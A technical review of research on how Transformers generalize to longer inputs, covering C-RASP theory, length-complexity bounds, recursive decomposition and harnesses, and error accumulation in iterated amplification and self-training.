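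Even so, the criterion does well with ordinary training. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained networks on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. The networks stayed accurate on tasks with a C-RASP program, but on the others accuracy fell steadily with length, whatever the random initialization. In *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?*, Jobanputra, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) explain why networks tend to fail on tasks without such a program. A Transformer can often represent a solution for any particular length, but longer inputs require a larger network or larger weights. If training favours simple solutions, it will find one that works only at the lengths it has seen.

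### How long must the training examples be?

The theorem of Huang and colleagues guarantees success at some finite training length but does not give that length. It could be 50 symbols, or too many for anyone to store.

Suppose a learner has to decide between the bracket program above and a copy with 5 in place of 4 in the second line. The shortest string on which the two programs give different answers is five opening brackets followed by five closing ones. So a learner that has seen every string of up to nine brackets, correctly labeled, still can't tell which program is right.

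Length complexity generalizes this example. It is the shortest input length such that seeing every example up to that length lets a learner identify any rule computed by a program up to a given size. If the examples stop at a shorter length, at least two programs within that size limit fit them all but compute different rules. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, show that the best possible learner returns the least complex program that fits all the examples.

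The length complexity is always finite because there are only finitely many programs of a given size. Chen and colleagues prove that it, or even an upper bound on it, can be computed if and only if an algorithm can decide whether two programs always give the same answers. Given such a bound, one could run both programs on every string up to that length, and if they agreed on all of these, they would agree on every longer string too.

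Yang and colleagues prove that length complexity has no computable bound even for C-RASP programs of depth two. Their proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers and variables by addition and multiplication, whether it has a whole-number solution. They translate each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution. The number of times each letter occurs in the string represents the value of a variable. To express x · y = z, for example, the string has one block of z's for every y, and the program uses counts to check that every block has as many z's as there are x's. If we could compute a bound on length complexity, we would know how many strings to try before concluding that the program accepts none, so we could decide whether each equation has a solution.

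Two-layer Transformers may still learn rules that extend to longer inputs, since some finite training length is enough for any particular program. But no formula can give a sufficient length for every program based on its size, because the required length grows faster than any computable function of that size.

The Transformers in this theorem round their numbers in most places but not inside the attention mechanism, which compares positions with one another. Real computers round everywhere. A Transformer with this fixed precision can count only up to a threshold, and Yang and colleagues show that it can do exactly what C-RASP programs can do without subtracting counts. For both, length complexity is exponential in size, and no better bound is possible in general. For example, a program that accepts strings with exactly a million a's can store that number in about 20 binary digits, but no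 string shorter than a million symbols can distinguish it from a program that accepts nothing.

Chen and colleagues had already found smaller bounds for simpler rules. Their one-layer programs accept a string if a × (number of 1s) − b × (length) − d is above zero, where a, b and d are whole numbers. With a = 2, b = 1 and d = 0, the program tests whether a string has more 1s than 0s. Their two-layer programs apply several tests of proportion to every opening part of the string, then take a weighted sum of how many times each test came out true.

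| Rules the learner considers | Measure of size | Training length |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata, which read one symbol at a time and remember only which of c states they are in | c | 2c − 2 is enough |
| One-layer C-RASP of the form above | Largest whole number allowed, T | On the order of T² is enough |
| Restricted two-layer C-RASP | T, and the number of first-layer tests, K | On the order of T<sup>O(K)</sup> is enough |
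| All C-RASP programs of depth two or more | Program size | No computable bound |
| Fixed-precision Transformers | Precision, width and number of layers | Exponential, and in the worst case necessary |

The table's bound for two-layer programs applies only to a restricted kind, so it doesn't conflict with the later entry that no bound exists. Yang and colleagues explain that the restricted programs cannot compare a difference of counts with a fixed number such as 4. They prove that no such program can recognize brackets of bounded depth, so none can express the rule in the example above.

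What a learner can infer from short examples depends heavily on the rules it considers. An automaton can compute parity with just two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", so a learner that considered only two-state automata could identify parity from all strings of at most two bits. Transformers fail on parity even after training on far longer examples because training doesn't steer them towards rules of this kind.

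Izzo and colleagues derive bounds for one- and two-layer networks in a different way. For any long input, they construct a short one that has nearly the same effect on the network, for instance by keeping the proportions of the symbols it attends to. Two networks that agree on all short inputs must therefore nearly agree on long ones. In the one-layer case, one part of the bound grows with |Σ|<sup>6</sup>/ε², where |Σ| is the number of different symbols and ε is the permitted error. These bounds don't conflict with the impossibility theorem either, because they require the network's internal functions to change smoothly, whereas simulating C-RASP programs seems to require abrupt jumps.

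### Perfect learning and ordinary accuracy

Yang and colleagues offer the impossibility theorem as one reason why length generalization is only ever partial in practice, though it may not explain every failure in the experiments. Networks may generalize from 50 symbols to 150, or from 40 to 500, but their accuracy always falls eventually as inputs get longer. They argue that length generalization must be even harder in ordinary training, because the theorem assumes a learner with every possible example and unlimited computing power.

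That argument holds for perfect learning, where one wrong answer on a string of any length counts as failure, so it doesn't establish much about typical accuracy. A network that made one mistake in a million might be perfectly useful, but it would count as a failure just like a network that guessed. The worst-case bound is also for the hardest rule of a given size, and the rule someone cares about may be far easier. The positive bounds are limited too, because they assume a learner that searches through all programs for the simplest one. Training a network by gradually adjusting its weights may not find that program, even when the examples are long enough.

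Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, come closer to the experiments by bounding average error, and they take into account how many examples the learner sees as well as how long those examples are. Suppose a fixed-precision Transformer fits m random strings of up to K letters perfectly. With high probability, its error rate on random strings that may be longer is then at most

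ρB / (m × a(K)).

Here B grows with the size of the networks involved, and ρ is a constant between 1 and 2. The factor a(K) is a lower bound on the chance that a string of K letters is long enough to show how the rule behaves in the long run. If K is below a threshold C, a(K) is zero and no number of examples gives a guarantee. Just above C, a(K) is positive but tiny, so a learner needs an enormous number of examples. It then rises quickly towards 1, after which longer strings hardly help.

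One of their test tasks asks whether every letter of an alphabet has appeared in a string. If the alphabet has 15 letters and each letter in the string is drawn at random, a 15-letter string contains all of them about three times in a million, so a network trained on 100,000 such strings may well never see a "yes". About 78% of 60-letter strings contain the whole alphabet, so making the strings four times as long gives the network more "yes" examples than making the training set a thousand times larger.

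Henry and colleagues trained ordinary Transformers on this task and two others, then tested them on strings five times as long as the training strings. Longer training strings greatly reduced the number of examples needed, roughly as the theory predicts. Learning more complicated rules took both longer strings and more of them, while the size of the trained network made little difference. The analysis covers only runs that got every training example right, so it doesn't show how often training reaches that point. The pattern fits the earlier addition results, in which going from 15 to 30 digits helped when extra examples didn't.

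### What researchers can predict in advance

For an exactly defined task, the first thing to check is whether it has a C-RASP program. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, call this framework the most predictive account of length generalization they know of. They also describe a case where checking only whether a program exists gives the wrong prediction. Although parity has no program, parity restricted to strings with at most 100 a's does, because the program can check the count of a's against each even number up to 100. The theory therefore predicts that networks will generalize to longer strings on this bounded task, but in experiments they don't.

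Zetzsche and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at the size of the program:

- Checking whether a string has more than k a's takes a program of size about log k, since the program only has to write down the number k.
- Checking whether the number of a's is even and at most 2k takes k + 1 separate comparisons.

They prove that, for C-RASP programs that never subtract counts and for those of depth one, the number of training examples required is at most exponential in program size. The best earlier bound was doubly exponential. The new bound is polynomial in k for the threshold task but possibly exponential for bounded parity. In their experiments, networks generalized almost perfectly to larger inputs on the threshold task and failed on bounded parity for moderate k. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that bounded parity must be hard, but program size clearly predicts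 generalization better than whether a program exists.

It is also increasingly possible to predict which position encodings will let a network handle longer inputs. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) defines a score that can be computed from a task and an encoding before training. The score measures whether the attention pattern that solves the task at the training length still picks out the right positions at a longer length. Over 2,625 measurements on trained models, it separated the combinations of task and encoding that worked on longer inputs from those that didn't. The score covers only a single attention head that attends by position. One task with a score of zero still worked on longer inputs because the network found the right symbols by their content.

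None of these methods gives the length at which a particular network will start to fail. Henry and colleagues say the constants in their bounds are too large to give realistic numbers, and Cai and colleagues saw different outcomes from different starting points with the same data. A network can fail on longer inputs even when a suitable program exists for the task. Sorting is on the list of tasks that extend, but *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports that training can produce either of two methods. Theory therefore gives a reasonable guess about whether networks can extend a new task, but researchers still have to test each trained network at the lengths they care about.

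Researchers also need an exact definition of the task before they can look for a program. Such a definition is easy to write for brackets and possible for many graph problems. Nobody knows how to write a C-RASP program that judges an economic policy. Even in natural-language benchmarks with known answers, harder questions often aren't longer than easy ones.

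## Does solving each subproblem in isolation extend that reach?

A network that gets forty-digit sums wrong may still add a single column of digits, plus a carry, correctly. If it receives each column as a separate problem, a forty-digit sum becomes forty familiar problems. Researchers have tried versions of this idea since 2015, first with small networks that imitate computer programs and more recently with large language models. On some tasks, it lets networks solve problems far larger than those they trained on, as long as someone has worked out how to split the task.

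### Programs that call themselves

Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, trained a network on execution traces, which record every step of a running program. A trace of an addition lists each digit the program writes, each carry, and each move to the next column, along with the part of the program that made the move. From these traces the network learned to choose the next step: call a subprogram, change something on a scratch pad, or stop. The network was an LSTM, an older design that reads its input step by step and carries a memory (its hidden state) between steps. Whenever the network called a subprogram, the system set that memory aside, started the subprogram with a blank one, and restored the old memory when the subprogram finished.

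One task was bubble sort, which sweeps through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. After training on 1,216 traces of lists of 2 to 20 digits, the network could sort lists of up to about 60. An ordinary LSTM trained on the same number of examples failed beyond 25. Past 60, the network's sweeps ran for the wrong number of steps, which suggests that it did not count reliably. It did better on addition. After training on sums of up to 20 digits, it made no mistakes on sums of up to 3,000 digits, the longest tested. Reed and de Freitas suggest that locality helped, since each step required only the few digits under the network's pointers.

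The sorting program ran in loops, and the network's memory carried over from one round to the next. A longer list meant a longer loop, which probably took the memory into states it had never reached in training. Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, replaced the loops with programs that call themselves. In their version of addition, the program adds one column, moves left and calls itself to do the rest. The new call starts with a blank memory, so only the scratch pad holds anything from the earlier columns. They kept the network design and changed only the training traces.

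For bubble sort they used just 100 traces, none from a list longer than two, and tested each trained network on 30 random lists at every length:

| List length | Loops throughout | Self-calls replace the outer loop only | Self-calls throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 23% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| 8, 20 and 90 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Replacing only the outer loop barely helped, because the loops inside each sweep still grew with the list.

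On quicksort, a faster sorting method, the self-calling version learned from four traces of five-item lists to sort every test list, up to 70 items. The looping version sorted 60% of 15-item lists and no 70-item lists. But on addition, and on ordering the points of a graph to respect its links, both versions worked at every size tested, up to 5,000 digits and 120 points. The self-calling version did better on these tasks only when the researchers cut the training data to almost nothing.

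Each call handles two digits and a carry in a fixed number of steps, whether the sum has three digits or 5,000. Every call is therefore in distribution, even if the whole problem is far outside it. In one test, Cai, Shin and Song trained the self-calling version on only five single-digit sums, and it could then add long numbers whose columns used those same five pairs.

Bounded calls also make it possible to prove that a trained network is correct on inputs of any length. Each call can involve only finitely many combinations of values, so the researchers worked out all of them, built test problems that produce every one, and checked that the network took the right step each time. The length bounds for Transformers don't guarantee that a particular trained network is correct.

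Getting this far took a lot of help from the designers. The traces spelled out every step, including the self-calls, so somebody had to know the algorithm already. In quicksort, the network gets yes-or-no answers, such as whether one number is at most as large as another, and never reads the numbers themselves. If the digits were photographs or speech, there would be far too many cases to check.

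Evans and colleagues saw a connection with iterated amplification, and one of the three projects they proposed in 2019 applies amplification to execution traces. But amplification uses decomposition only during training, while the networks of Cai, Shin and Song also decompose problems when they are in use.

### One long text or many short ones

Language models usually solve multi-step problems by chain of thought, writing all the intermediate steps in one continuous text. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, propose recursive models instead. When a recursive model reaches a subproblem, it opens a fresh context containing only that subproblem, solves it there with the same network, and passes back only the answer. It can split a subproblem further in the same way. Yang, Srebro and Li prove that any computable problem can be split so that each subtask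 needs exponentially less text in view than a single continuous text would require. The proof does not show that a network will learn to solve these subtasks.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the learning in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, using expressions such as `add(sum_of_squares(2, 3), double(4))`. The arithmetic is modulo 10, so only the last digit counts. Running this example takes 100 tokens (words, digits and symbols). `sum_of_squares(2, 3)` opens a call, which becomes `add(square(2), square(3))` and opens a further call for each square. Those calls return 4 and 9, which add up to 13, so the sum of squares returns 3. `double(4)` returns 8, and 3 plus 8 is 11, so the final answer is 1.

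The chain-of-thought network trains on all 100 tokens as one text, while the recursive network trains on the same tokens split into 11 pieces. In the piece for `square(3)`, the input is only `square(3)`, without the larger expression, and the network learns to return 9. Both networks are six-layer Transformers with about ten million parameters, trained on the same expressions. Some functions, such as factorial, call themselves, so evaluating a short expression can take thousands of tokens.

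In distribution, isolation made little difference. The recursive network needed fewer examples to become accurate, but with enough of them both networks were nearly perfect. Theory suggests the same. By a standard bound, if the learner's rule takes k bits to describe and fits n random training examples, then with probability 1 − δ its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

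Yang, Li and colleagues prove that a chain-of-thought Transformer can identify from the full text which piece is currently open and then apply the recursive network's rule to it. This adds a fixed number of layers and multiplies the number of parameters by at most a constant, so the description length k and the bound grow by little more than a constant factor.

Longer runs gave very different results. After training both networks on runs of up to 595 tokens, the researchers measured how often each got the final answer right:

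| Length of the run, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Recursive | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 99.6–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Most answers are single digits, so 10% is about what guessing would achieve. In a separate test, the networks trained on runs with at most ten levels of calls and were tested on deeper ones, some more than twice as deep. The recursive network's accuracy stayed high, while the chain-of-thought network's fell steadily.

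The recursive network's accuracy drops in the last row partly because some of those runs contained pieces longer than any in training, where the longest had 115 tokens. Excluding the runs with longer pieces raised accuracy from 76.4% to 85.0%. Rare errors could account for much of the remaining drop. At 11 pieces per 100 tokens, a run of 3,000 tokens has about 330 pieces, so a network that got one piece in 2,000 wrong would make an error in about 15% of such runs.

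### Shortcuts in the surrounding text

The chain-of-thought network could represent the right rule but evidently learned a different one. Yang, Li and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to favour simple rules. They model training as a learner that selects the shortest rule consistent with all the examples. A rule that reads the full text can use anything in it, such as the length of the run or a number left over from an earlier call. If one of these predicts the answer throughout training, a rule that relies on it may be shorter than the intended one, in which case the learner selects it.

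They prove that such a rule must fail on at least one subproblem from its own training data when given that subproblem alone, even though it answers the same subproblem correctly in the middle of a run. Suppose a full-text rule fits the data and is shorter than every fitting rule that reads only the open piece. If its answer for a piece never depended on the surrounding text, it would still fit the data when given the piece alone. It would then be a fitting piece-only rule, which contradicts the assumption that it is shorter than all of them.

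To test whether trained networks behave like this, they built six training sets in which some feature of the full text matched the answer. In one set, the task was `add(square(square(Z)), Y)`, where Z was an expression with value z, and they chose Y so that the answer was always z. If z is 3, squaring it twice gives 81, which counts as 1, and setting Y to 2 brings the answer back to 3. At test time, they chose Y independently of z, which broke this link. The value z still appeared earlier in the full text, and the chain-of-thought network gave it as its answer in 92.7% of cases and got only 7.0% right. The recursive network, which had only the twice-squared value to work with at the final step, got 87.3% right.

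Another set asked whether a sum was even. In training, the correct answer always matched whether the final answer appeared at an even or odd position in the text. On tests where this no longer held, the chain-of-thought network scored 9.7% and the recursive network 99.7%. Across all six sets, the chain-of-thought network scored at least 99.7% on examples like those in training, but 0.3% to 14.7% when the feature no longer matched the answer. The recursive network scored 86.0% to 99.7% on the same altered tests.

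These experiments show that networks can learn such shortcuts, but not how often ordinary data contain them. The researchers planted features that the recursive network could not access, and left out versions in which it could have learned the same shortcut from its own piece. The length tests had no planted features, so they do not reveal which rule the chain-of-thought network learned.

The guarantee for recursive networks is also narrower than their scores might suggest. If such a network answers a subproblem correctly in training, it will answer it correctly in any context, because it never reads the context. The guarantee doesn't cover subproblems that weren't in training. Arithmetic modulo 10 has few possible subproblems, since there are only ten ways to square a digit and a hundred ways to add two, so even a very long run contains many that the network already knows. On a task where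 most subproblems are new, isolation would remove distractions, but the network would still have to generalize to those new subproblems.

### Harnesses for large language models

Large language models seldom have neatly labelled runs to train on. Developers can still isolate subproblems by putting the model inside a harness, software that controls what text goes into each call to the model and what happens to the output. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a harness for inputs too long for a model to handle well. It stores the input in a programming environment and gives the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and how it begins. The model then writes code that reads parts of the input, calls a language model on selected pieces (thousands if needed) and stores the results.

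They tested GPT-5, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, without further training. In the OOLONG benchmark, a model has to classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results. The questions in OOLONG-Pairs are about pairs of entries, so the work grows with the square of the list's length.

| GPT-5 | OOLONG score | OOLONG-Pairs score |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| With the programming environment but no further model calls | 36.0 | 43.9 |
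| With one level of calls | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| With up to three levels of calls | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Much of the gain on pairs came from the programming environment, not from isolated calls. On OOLONG, however, the environment helped only when the model could also make calls.

More levels weren't always better. Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, scored 48.0 on OOLONG with one level and 32.0 with three. It often made syntax errors in its code, and with more levels these errors spread to the calls below.

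The model also has to find a good way to split the problem. LongCoT-mini is a set of long reasoning problems made of interdependent parts. The harness raised GPT-5.2's overall score on it from 38.7% to 50.6%, but the mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% and the computer science score from 40.4% to 11.0%. With added hints about how to split the problems, mathematics rose to 32.0%, computer science to 46.0% and the overall score to 65.6%.

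Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, ran a test closer to length generalization. They used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter model on short versions of six tasks, with and without a harness, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In OOLONG, for example, inputs grew from 32,000 tokens to 256,000. Without a harness, the model often scored higher on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. With the recursive harness, gains on the long tasks closely tracked gains on the short ones. They call a task "locally in-distribution" when every call gets a familiar, solvable input even though the whole task is new.

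Isolated calls alone were not enough. Pi, a more conventional harness, could also hand work to fresh copies of the model, but on some tasks models using it learned habits that suited only short inputs, such as reading fixed portions of the data or writing out long lists by hand. The calls were unnecessary on GraphWalks, a set of graph problems, because models in several harnesses learned to write a short program that solved the problem at any size. The calls made the difference on tasks like OOLONG, where code can't easily classify each entry by question type. Algorithmic toy tasks are therefore a poor test of isolated calls for any model that can program, since it can write the algorithm instead of decomposing the task.

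Training also carried over to new subjects when the work could be split the same way, for instance from matching documents by writing style to matching mathematics problems. It carried over poorly to tasks that needed a different split. On eight harder benchmarks, training on the short tasks raised the average score of a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, only from 46.1 to 48.5 in the same harness. Another version of the model, RLM-27B, reached 58.5, but with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which had studied separate data from each benchmark, worked out a strategy and built practice tasks around it.

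Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab also measured how much isolation helps when a model can already solve each subproblem. They took 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time and chained them in groups of four, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. At its single-task success rate, the model would complete about 90% of the chains. It completed 55.2% when it worked through all four tasks in one growing context. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered this to 47.2%. After training on examples of such handovers, it completed 77.5%.

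The original Qwen3.8-27B solved only 57.7% of the single tasks, and the same handover training lowered its success rate on chains from 19.3% to 9.9%. So isolation helped only a model that could already solve the single tasks and had been trained on handovers.

### Subproblems that need their surroundings

All these gains depend on being able to state a subproblem without its surroundings. For example, `square(3)` has the same answer wherever it occurs. Some less mechanical problems also split this way. Evans and colleagues give the example of finding the derivative of f at 1, where f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³ and g(y) = y − 2. The first subproblem is to write f as a polynomial, which gives 3x³ + x² − 2x. The next solver can differentiate that polynomial without knowing g, which gives 9x² + 2x − 2. The last solver needs only this derivative to substitute 1 and get 9.

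Other questions are harder to split into parts that can be answered separately. Whether a clause in a contract is acceptable can depend on a definition forty pages earlier, and whether a study's result is sound can depend on how someone collected the data. Whoever poses the subquestion then has to know which context is relevant and include it. Including too much may make the subquestion longer than any the network trained on, as happened in the longest expression runs, and if something essential is missing, the network won't have the information it needs to answer reliably.

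Yang, Li and colleagues came across the second problem while designing their shortcut tests. In some versions, the piece the recursive network was reading didn't determine which of several earlier values to return, so the network could fail even when no shortcut was involved. They dropped those versions because they wanted to study only shortcuts, but an overseer who needs such a question answered can't leave it out.

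## Does iterated amplification need this generalization, and how do its errors build up?

Iterated amplification discards its decompositions after training and leaves an ordinary network that answers each question in one call. Such networks often fail on problems only slightly larger than those they trained on. But amplification keeps producing labels as the problems grow, and the network has to extrapolate only to sizes for which it had no labels.

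### New labels at every size

Suppose X, the model in training, has mastered permutations of 8 items and the curriculum moves on to 9. X may at first get every question about the new permutations wrong, but H′, the network that imitates the overseer, can still answer squares and cubes by lookup, and X can build up from those to the highest powers, as it did with 8 items. Whatever X carries over from 8 items speeds this up, but X could learn each new size from scratch.

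The 2018 test set included only problem sizes for which amplification had made labels. Failure on graphs of 65 points would not have refuted the method, since further rounds at that size could have trained the network to handle them too. As long as the supervisor can always run another round, the network doesn't need to work beyond the sizes it has trained on.

In the 2018 experiments, the overseer program kept answering questions at the current size throughout training, so H′ always had recent examples to imitate. Human overseers would answer much more slowly, and at some point H′ would have to split questions larger than any a person had split for it. Even a simple rule can be hard to extend to larger questions. For example, to halve an exponent written in binary, H′ has to copy every digit except the last, so 1100100 (100) becomes 110010 (50). Transformers tend to fail at copying strings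 with many repeated symbols when the strings are longer than those they were trained on.

Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, built a loop that depends on this kind of extrapolation. They taught a pretrained language model with 582 million parameters to add numbers of up to six digits, either by giving the total at once (a fast answer) or by doing one step of the school method (a slow step), which adds the last digits and states the shorter sum that remains. After this training, the model's fast answers to seven-digit sums were still poor, but its slow steps were almost perfect. The loop could not have started if the slow steps had failed at seven digits, because the model used them to make its own labels. It shortened a seven-digit sum several times, guessed the total after each step, and took the most common guess. Training on those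 totals taught it to add seven-digit numbers directly, and then the loop moved on to eight. The model reached 29 digits with over 98% accuracy without being given a correct answer for anything longer than six.

X also has to generalize if the pool of training questions lacks something that H, the overseer, asks. If the pool held only powers from 32 to 63, H would ask about powers from 16 to 31, X would have no labels for them, and training could not start. Such gaps are easy to avoid when subquestions are smaller copies of the question. But in a realistic task that Christiano and colleagues work through, comparing two designs for a transit system, the subquestions lead from the cost of each design to the trade-off between present and future costs, and then to interest rates on debt. If nobody thought to include finance in the pool, X would have to generalize to a new subject, and experiments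 on length are little evidence of whether it could.

### Splitting questions after training

Someone may eventually ask a question larger than any in the last round of training. Developers could rely on a single call to X, with all the risks of length generalization, or keep using H′ to split questions after training. AlphaZero similarly searches through possible moves before it plays in a match. Evans and colleagues suggest trying this approach on a set of school mathematics problems. A standard Transformer had scored 76% on problems like those it was trained on and 50% on problems with quantities outside the training range.

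Permutation powering shows how much this could help. Suppose X has trained on powers up to 63 and someone asks for σ<sup>1000</sup>(x). Halving 1,000 four times, rounding down, gives 500, 250, 125 and 62, so the system can get the answer from sixteen calls for σ<sup>62</sup> and eight lookups. Every call to X is then within the range it trained on, so X doesn't have to extrapolate, though H′ still has to halve numbers longer than those it trained on.

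Decomposition at run time lets a model answer larger questions only if the subquestions are smaller in whatever respect made the original too large. It fails when the permutation itself is too large, because each subquestion about a 100-item permutation includes all 100 items, so X gets an unfamiliar context however small the exponent is. The system would have to keep splitting until only lookups remained, which for σ<sup>1000</sup> means a thousand lookups. Shortest path is worse still, because the rule for finding the first point on the path starts by asking X that same question. Without a trained X to supply a guess, the splitting never ends.

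### What one call cannot do

Distilling the decomposition into one call saves computation, but it isn't always possible. Multiplying large integers is too hard for a small standard network to learn even from true labels, and Evans and colleagues add that learning from its own answers is generally harder still. They also point out that no model can, in general, do the work of an exponential tree of calls in a single call. A single call does a fixed amount of computation for an input of a given length, whereas each new level doubles the number of calls in the tree and makes the question only slightly longer.

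Some trees do compress, because much of their work is repetitive. In the earlier example, σ moved item 1 around a loop of five items. To find σ<sup>13</sup>(1), X could divide 13 by 5 and apply σ only three times, for the remainder. This gives 2, the same answer as before, and the method takes hardly any more work for σ<sup>1000</sup>(1). Christiano and colleagues want X to be free to find methods like this, since solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole.

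Other trees have no such known shortcut. In wildcard search, a pattern with s stars covers 2<sup>s</sup> strings. The 2018 patterns had at most six stars, and the context listed every non-zero value of f. Suppose the context instead gave a logical formula, and f was 1 for each string that satisfied it. H could split the question in the same way, but the answer would be the number of solutions to the formula. No known algorithm can compute this number in a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of stars. With enough stars, X would probably have to approximate.

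An approximation can still be very good. AlphaZero's network condenses an exponentially large tree of possible games and plays impressively by human standards, though not perfectly. But AlphaZero has an outside check on its answers, which amplification lacks. The 2018 experiments couldn't measure how much distillation might lose on harder tasks, because a small Transformer could learn all five tasks when trained on the true answers.

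Evans and colleagues propose falling back on amplification when distillation falls short. The system would first get a fast answer from one call to the model, then decide whether to run a slower process that splits the question and makes up to n calls. It could base this decision on the model's confidence if the model is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The same test could save work in training, since questions the model already answers perfectly don't need to be amplified. Evans and colleagues cite evidence that modern networks are poorly calibrated by default, though a simple correction helps. They also expect distillation errors to be larger on inputs unlike the training data. The model's confidence may also be unreliable on those inputs, where the fallback would matter most. They proposed this as a project for others and ran no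 experiments.

### From 99% to 53% in six levels

Even small distillation errors can add up over many levels. Take the earlier example of a model that is right 99% of the time on the simplest questions, where each harder question needs two answers from the level below. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, accuracy after d levels is

0.99<sup>2<sup>d</sup></sup>.

Accuracy then falls to 98%, 96%, 92%, 85%, 72% and about 53% over six levels. If imperfect distillation spoils another 1% of answers at each level, accuracy after six levels is 28%. To stay at 99% for twenty levels without correction, X could make no more than about one error in 100 million on the simplest questions.

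Voting can reverse this. Needing two subanswers roughly doubles a small error rate ε, while a majority vote among three independent answers turns an error rate of ε into about 3ε². Combining the two steps gives about 12ε², which is smaller than ε whenever ε is below 1/12, or about 8%. An error rate of 1% would then fall to about 0.002% after two levels.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses a stronger form of voting, in which a language model repeats each small step until one answer leads by k votes. Suppose the model gives the right answer 90% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 10%. The odds that the wrong answer gets k votes ahead first are 1 to 9<sup>k</sup>. With k = 8, that is about one in 43 million, so the model would complete a million steps without a mistake about 98% of the time.

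These calculations hold only if the errors are independent. If a network misreads a certain kind of question every time, a hundred votes from it will all give the same wrong answer.

### Why random errors fade and systematic ones stay

Distillation can also remove errors without any voting. Suppose a random 10% of X's training labels are wrong. The correct procedure still predicts the other 90%. Since training tends to favour simple rules and no simple rule predicts the mistakes, X may learn the procedure and become more accurate than its labels. This works only if X has enough examples to learn the procedure and doesn't memorize individual mistakes. The 2018 system reduced the risk of memorizing by regularly replacing its training pairs.

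Systematic errors don't average out. If X always drops the last carry in a long sum, every label that depends on such a sum is wrong in the same way. A rule that drops the carry then fits the labels better than the correct rule, so X learns to drop it again in the next round.

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) compared scattered errors with shared ones. They took a network that could already add 18-digit numbers and trained it on 19-digit sums, replacing some of the answers with random numbers of the same length. It still learned well when 80% of the new answers were random. It did worse when trained on its own answers than on randomly corrupted answers of about the same accuracy. Calculations that assume independent errors therefore overestimate the harm from scattered mistakes and don't account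 for shared ones.

### Training on one's own answers

That comparison was part of a larger set of experiments on networks that make their own labels with no overseer. Lee and colleagues first trained a six-layer Transformer with 14 million parameters on easy problems with correct answers. In each later round, the network answered 50,000 slightly harder problems (most often one digit or one step longer), then trained on its own answers and all the earlier data. No overseer split the problems, so every round relied on the network to extrapolate a little, which X does not need to do in amplification.

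| Task | Largest size with correct labels | Size reached | Filter on the network's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, digits reversed | 16 digits | 100 digits, nearly perfect | None |
| Copying or reversing a string | 10 characters | Over 120 characters | None |
| Addition, ordinary notation | 10 digits | 70 digits, over 98% correct | Drop answers that are too short |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | 9 × 9 digits, nearly perfect | Drop short answers and require four of five networks to agree |
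| Shortest path through a 30-point maze | 9 links | Nearly 30 links | Require three networks to agree |

The filters were essential for the three harder tasks. Without them, accuracy on ordinary addition and mazes collapsed after some rounds, and multiplication reached only 13.7% on 6 × 6 digits after seven rounds. Voting made the labels much more accurate. On one set of multiplication problems, individual networks averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that at least four of the five networks agreed on were correct.

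Lee and colleagues also tested what made the voting work. A single network did worse when given five times as many of its own answers. Voting helped less when all the networks trained on the same self-made answers than when each made its own, presumably because networks with the same training data share more mistakes. For mazes, replacing the vote with a program that checked whether each move followed a real link worked about as well.

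None of these filters requires an answer key, but the length filter requires some knowledge of the task. It works because the networks typically err by dropping digits or steps, and because people know that longer problems should have longer answers. An overseer judging a transit design has no comparable sign that an answer is wrong.

When filtering fails, errors in one round's labels lower accuracy in the next, which makes the following labels worse. Zhang and Parkes call this error avalanching. They found it ruined training within a few rounds unless they also checked whether the model gave consistent answers to equivalent versions of a question. Even with those checks, accumulated errors eventually stopped their loop.

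Lee and colleagues deliberately triggered avalanches by adding mistakes after round 5 or round 20 and letting training continue for five more rounds. Accuracy held up to a certain level of mistakes, then crashed. That level was higher after round 20 than after round 5. Realistic mistakes, such as a missing digit or a digit off by one, did more harm than random answers. The network also tended to memorize its own errors. It got worse over time on problems it had earlier labelled wrongly, although it often still learned to solve longer ones.

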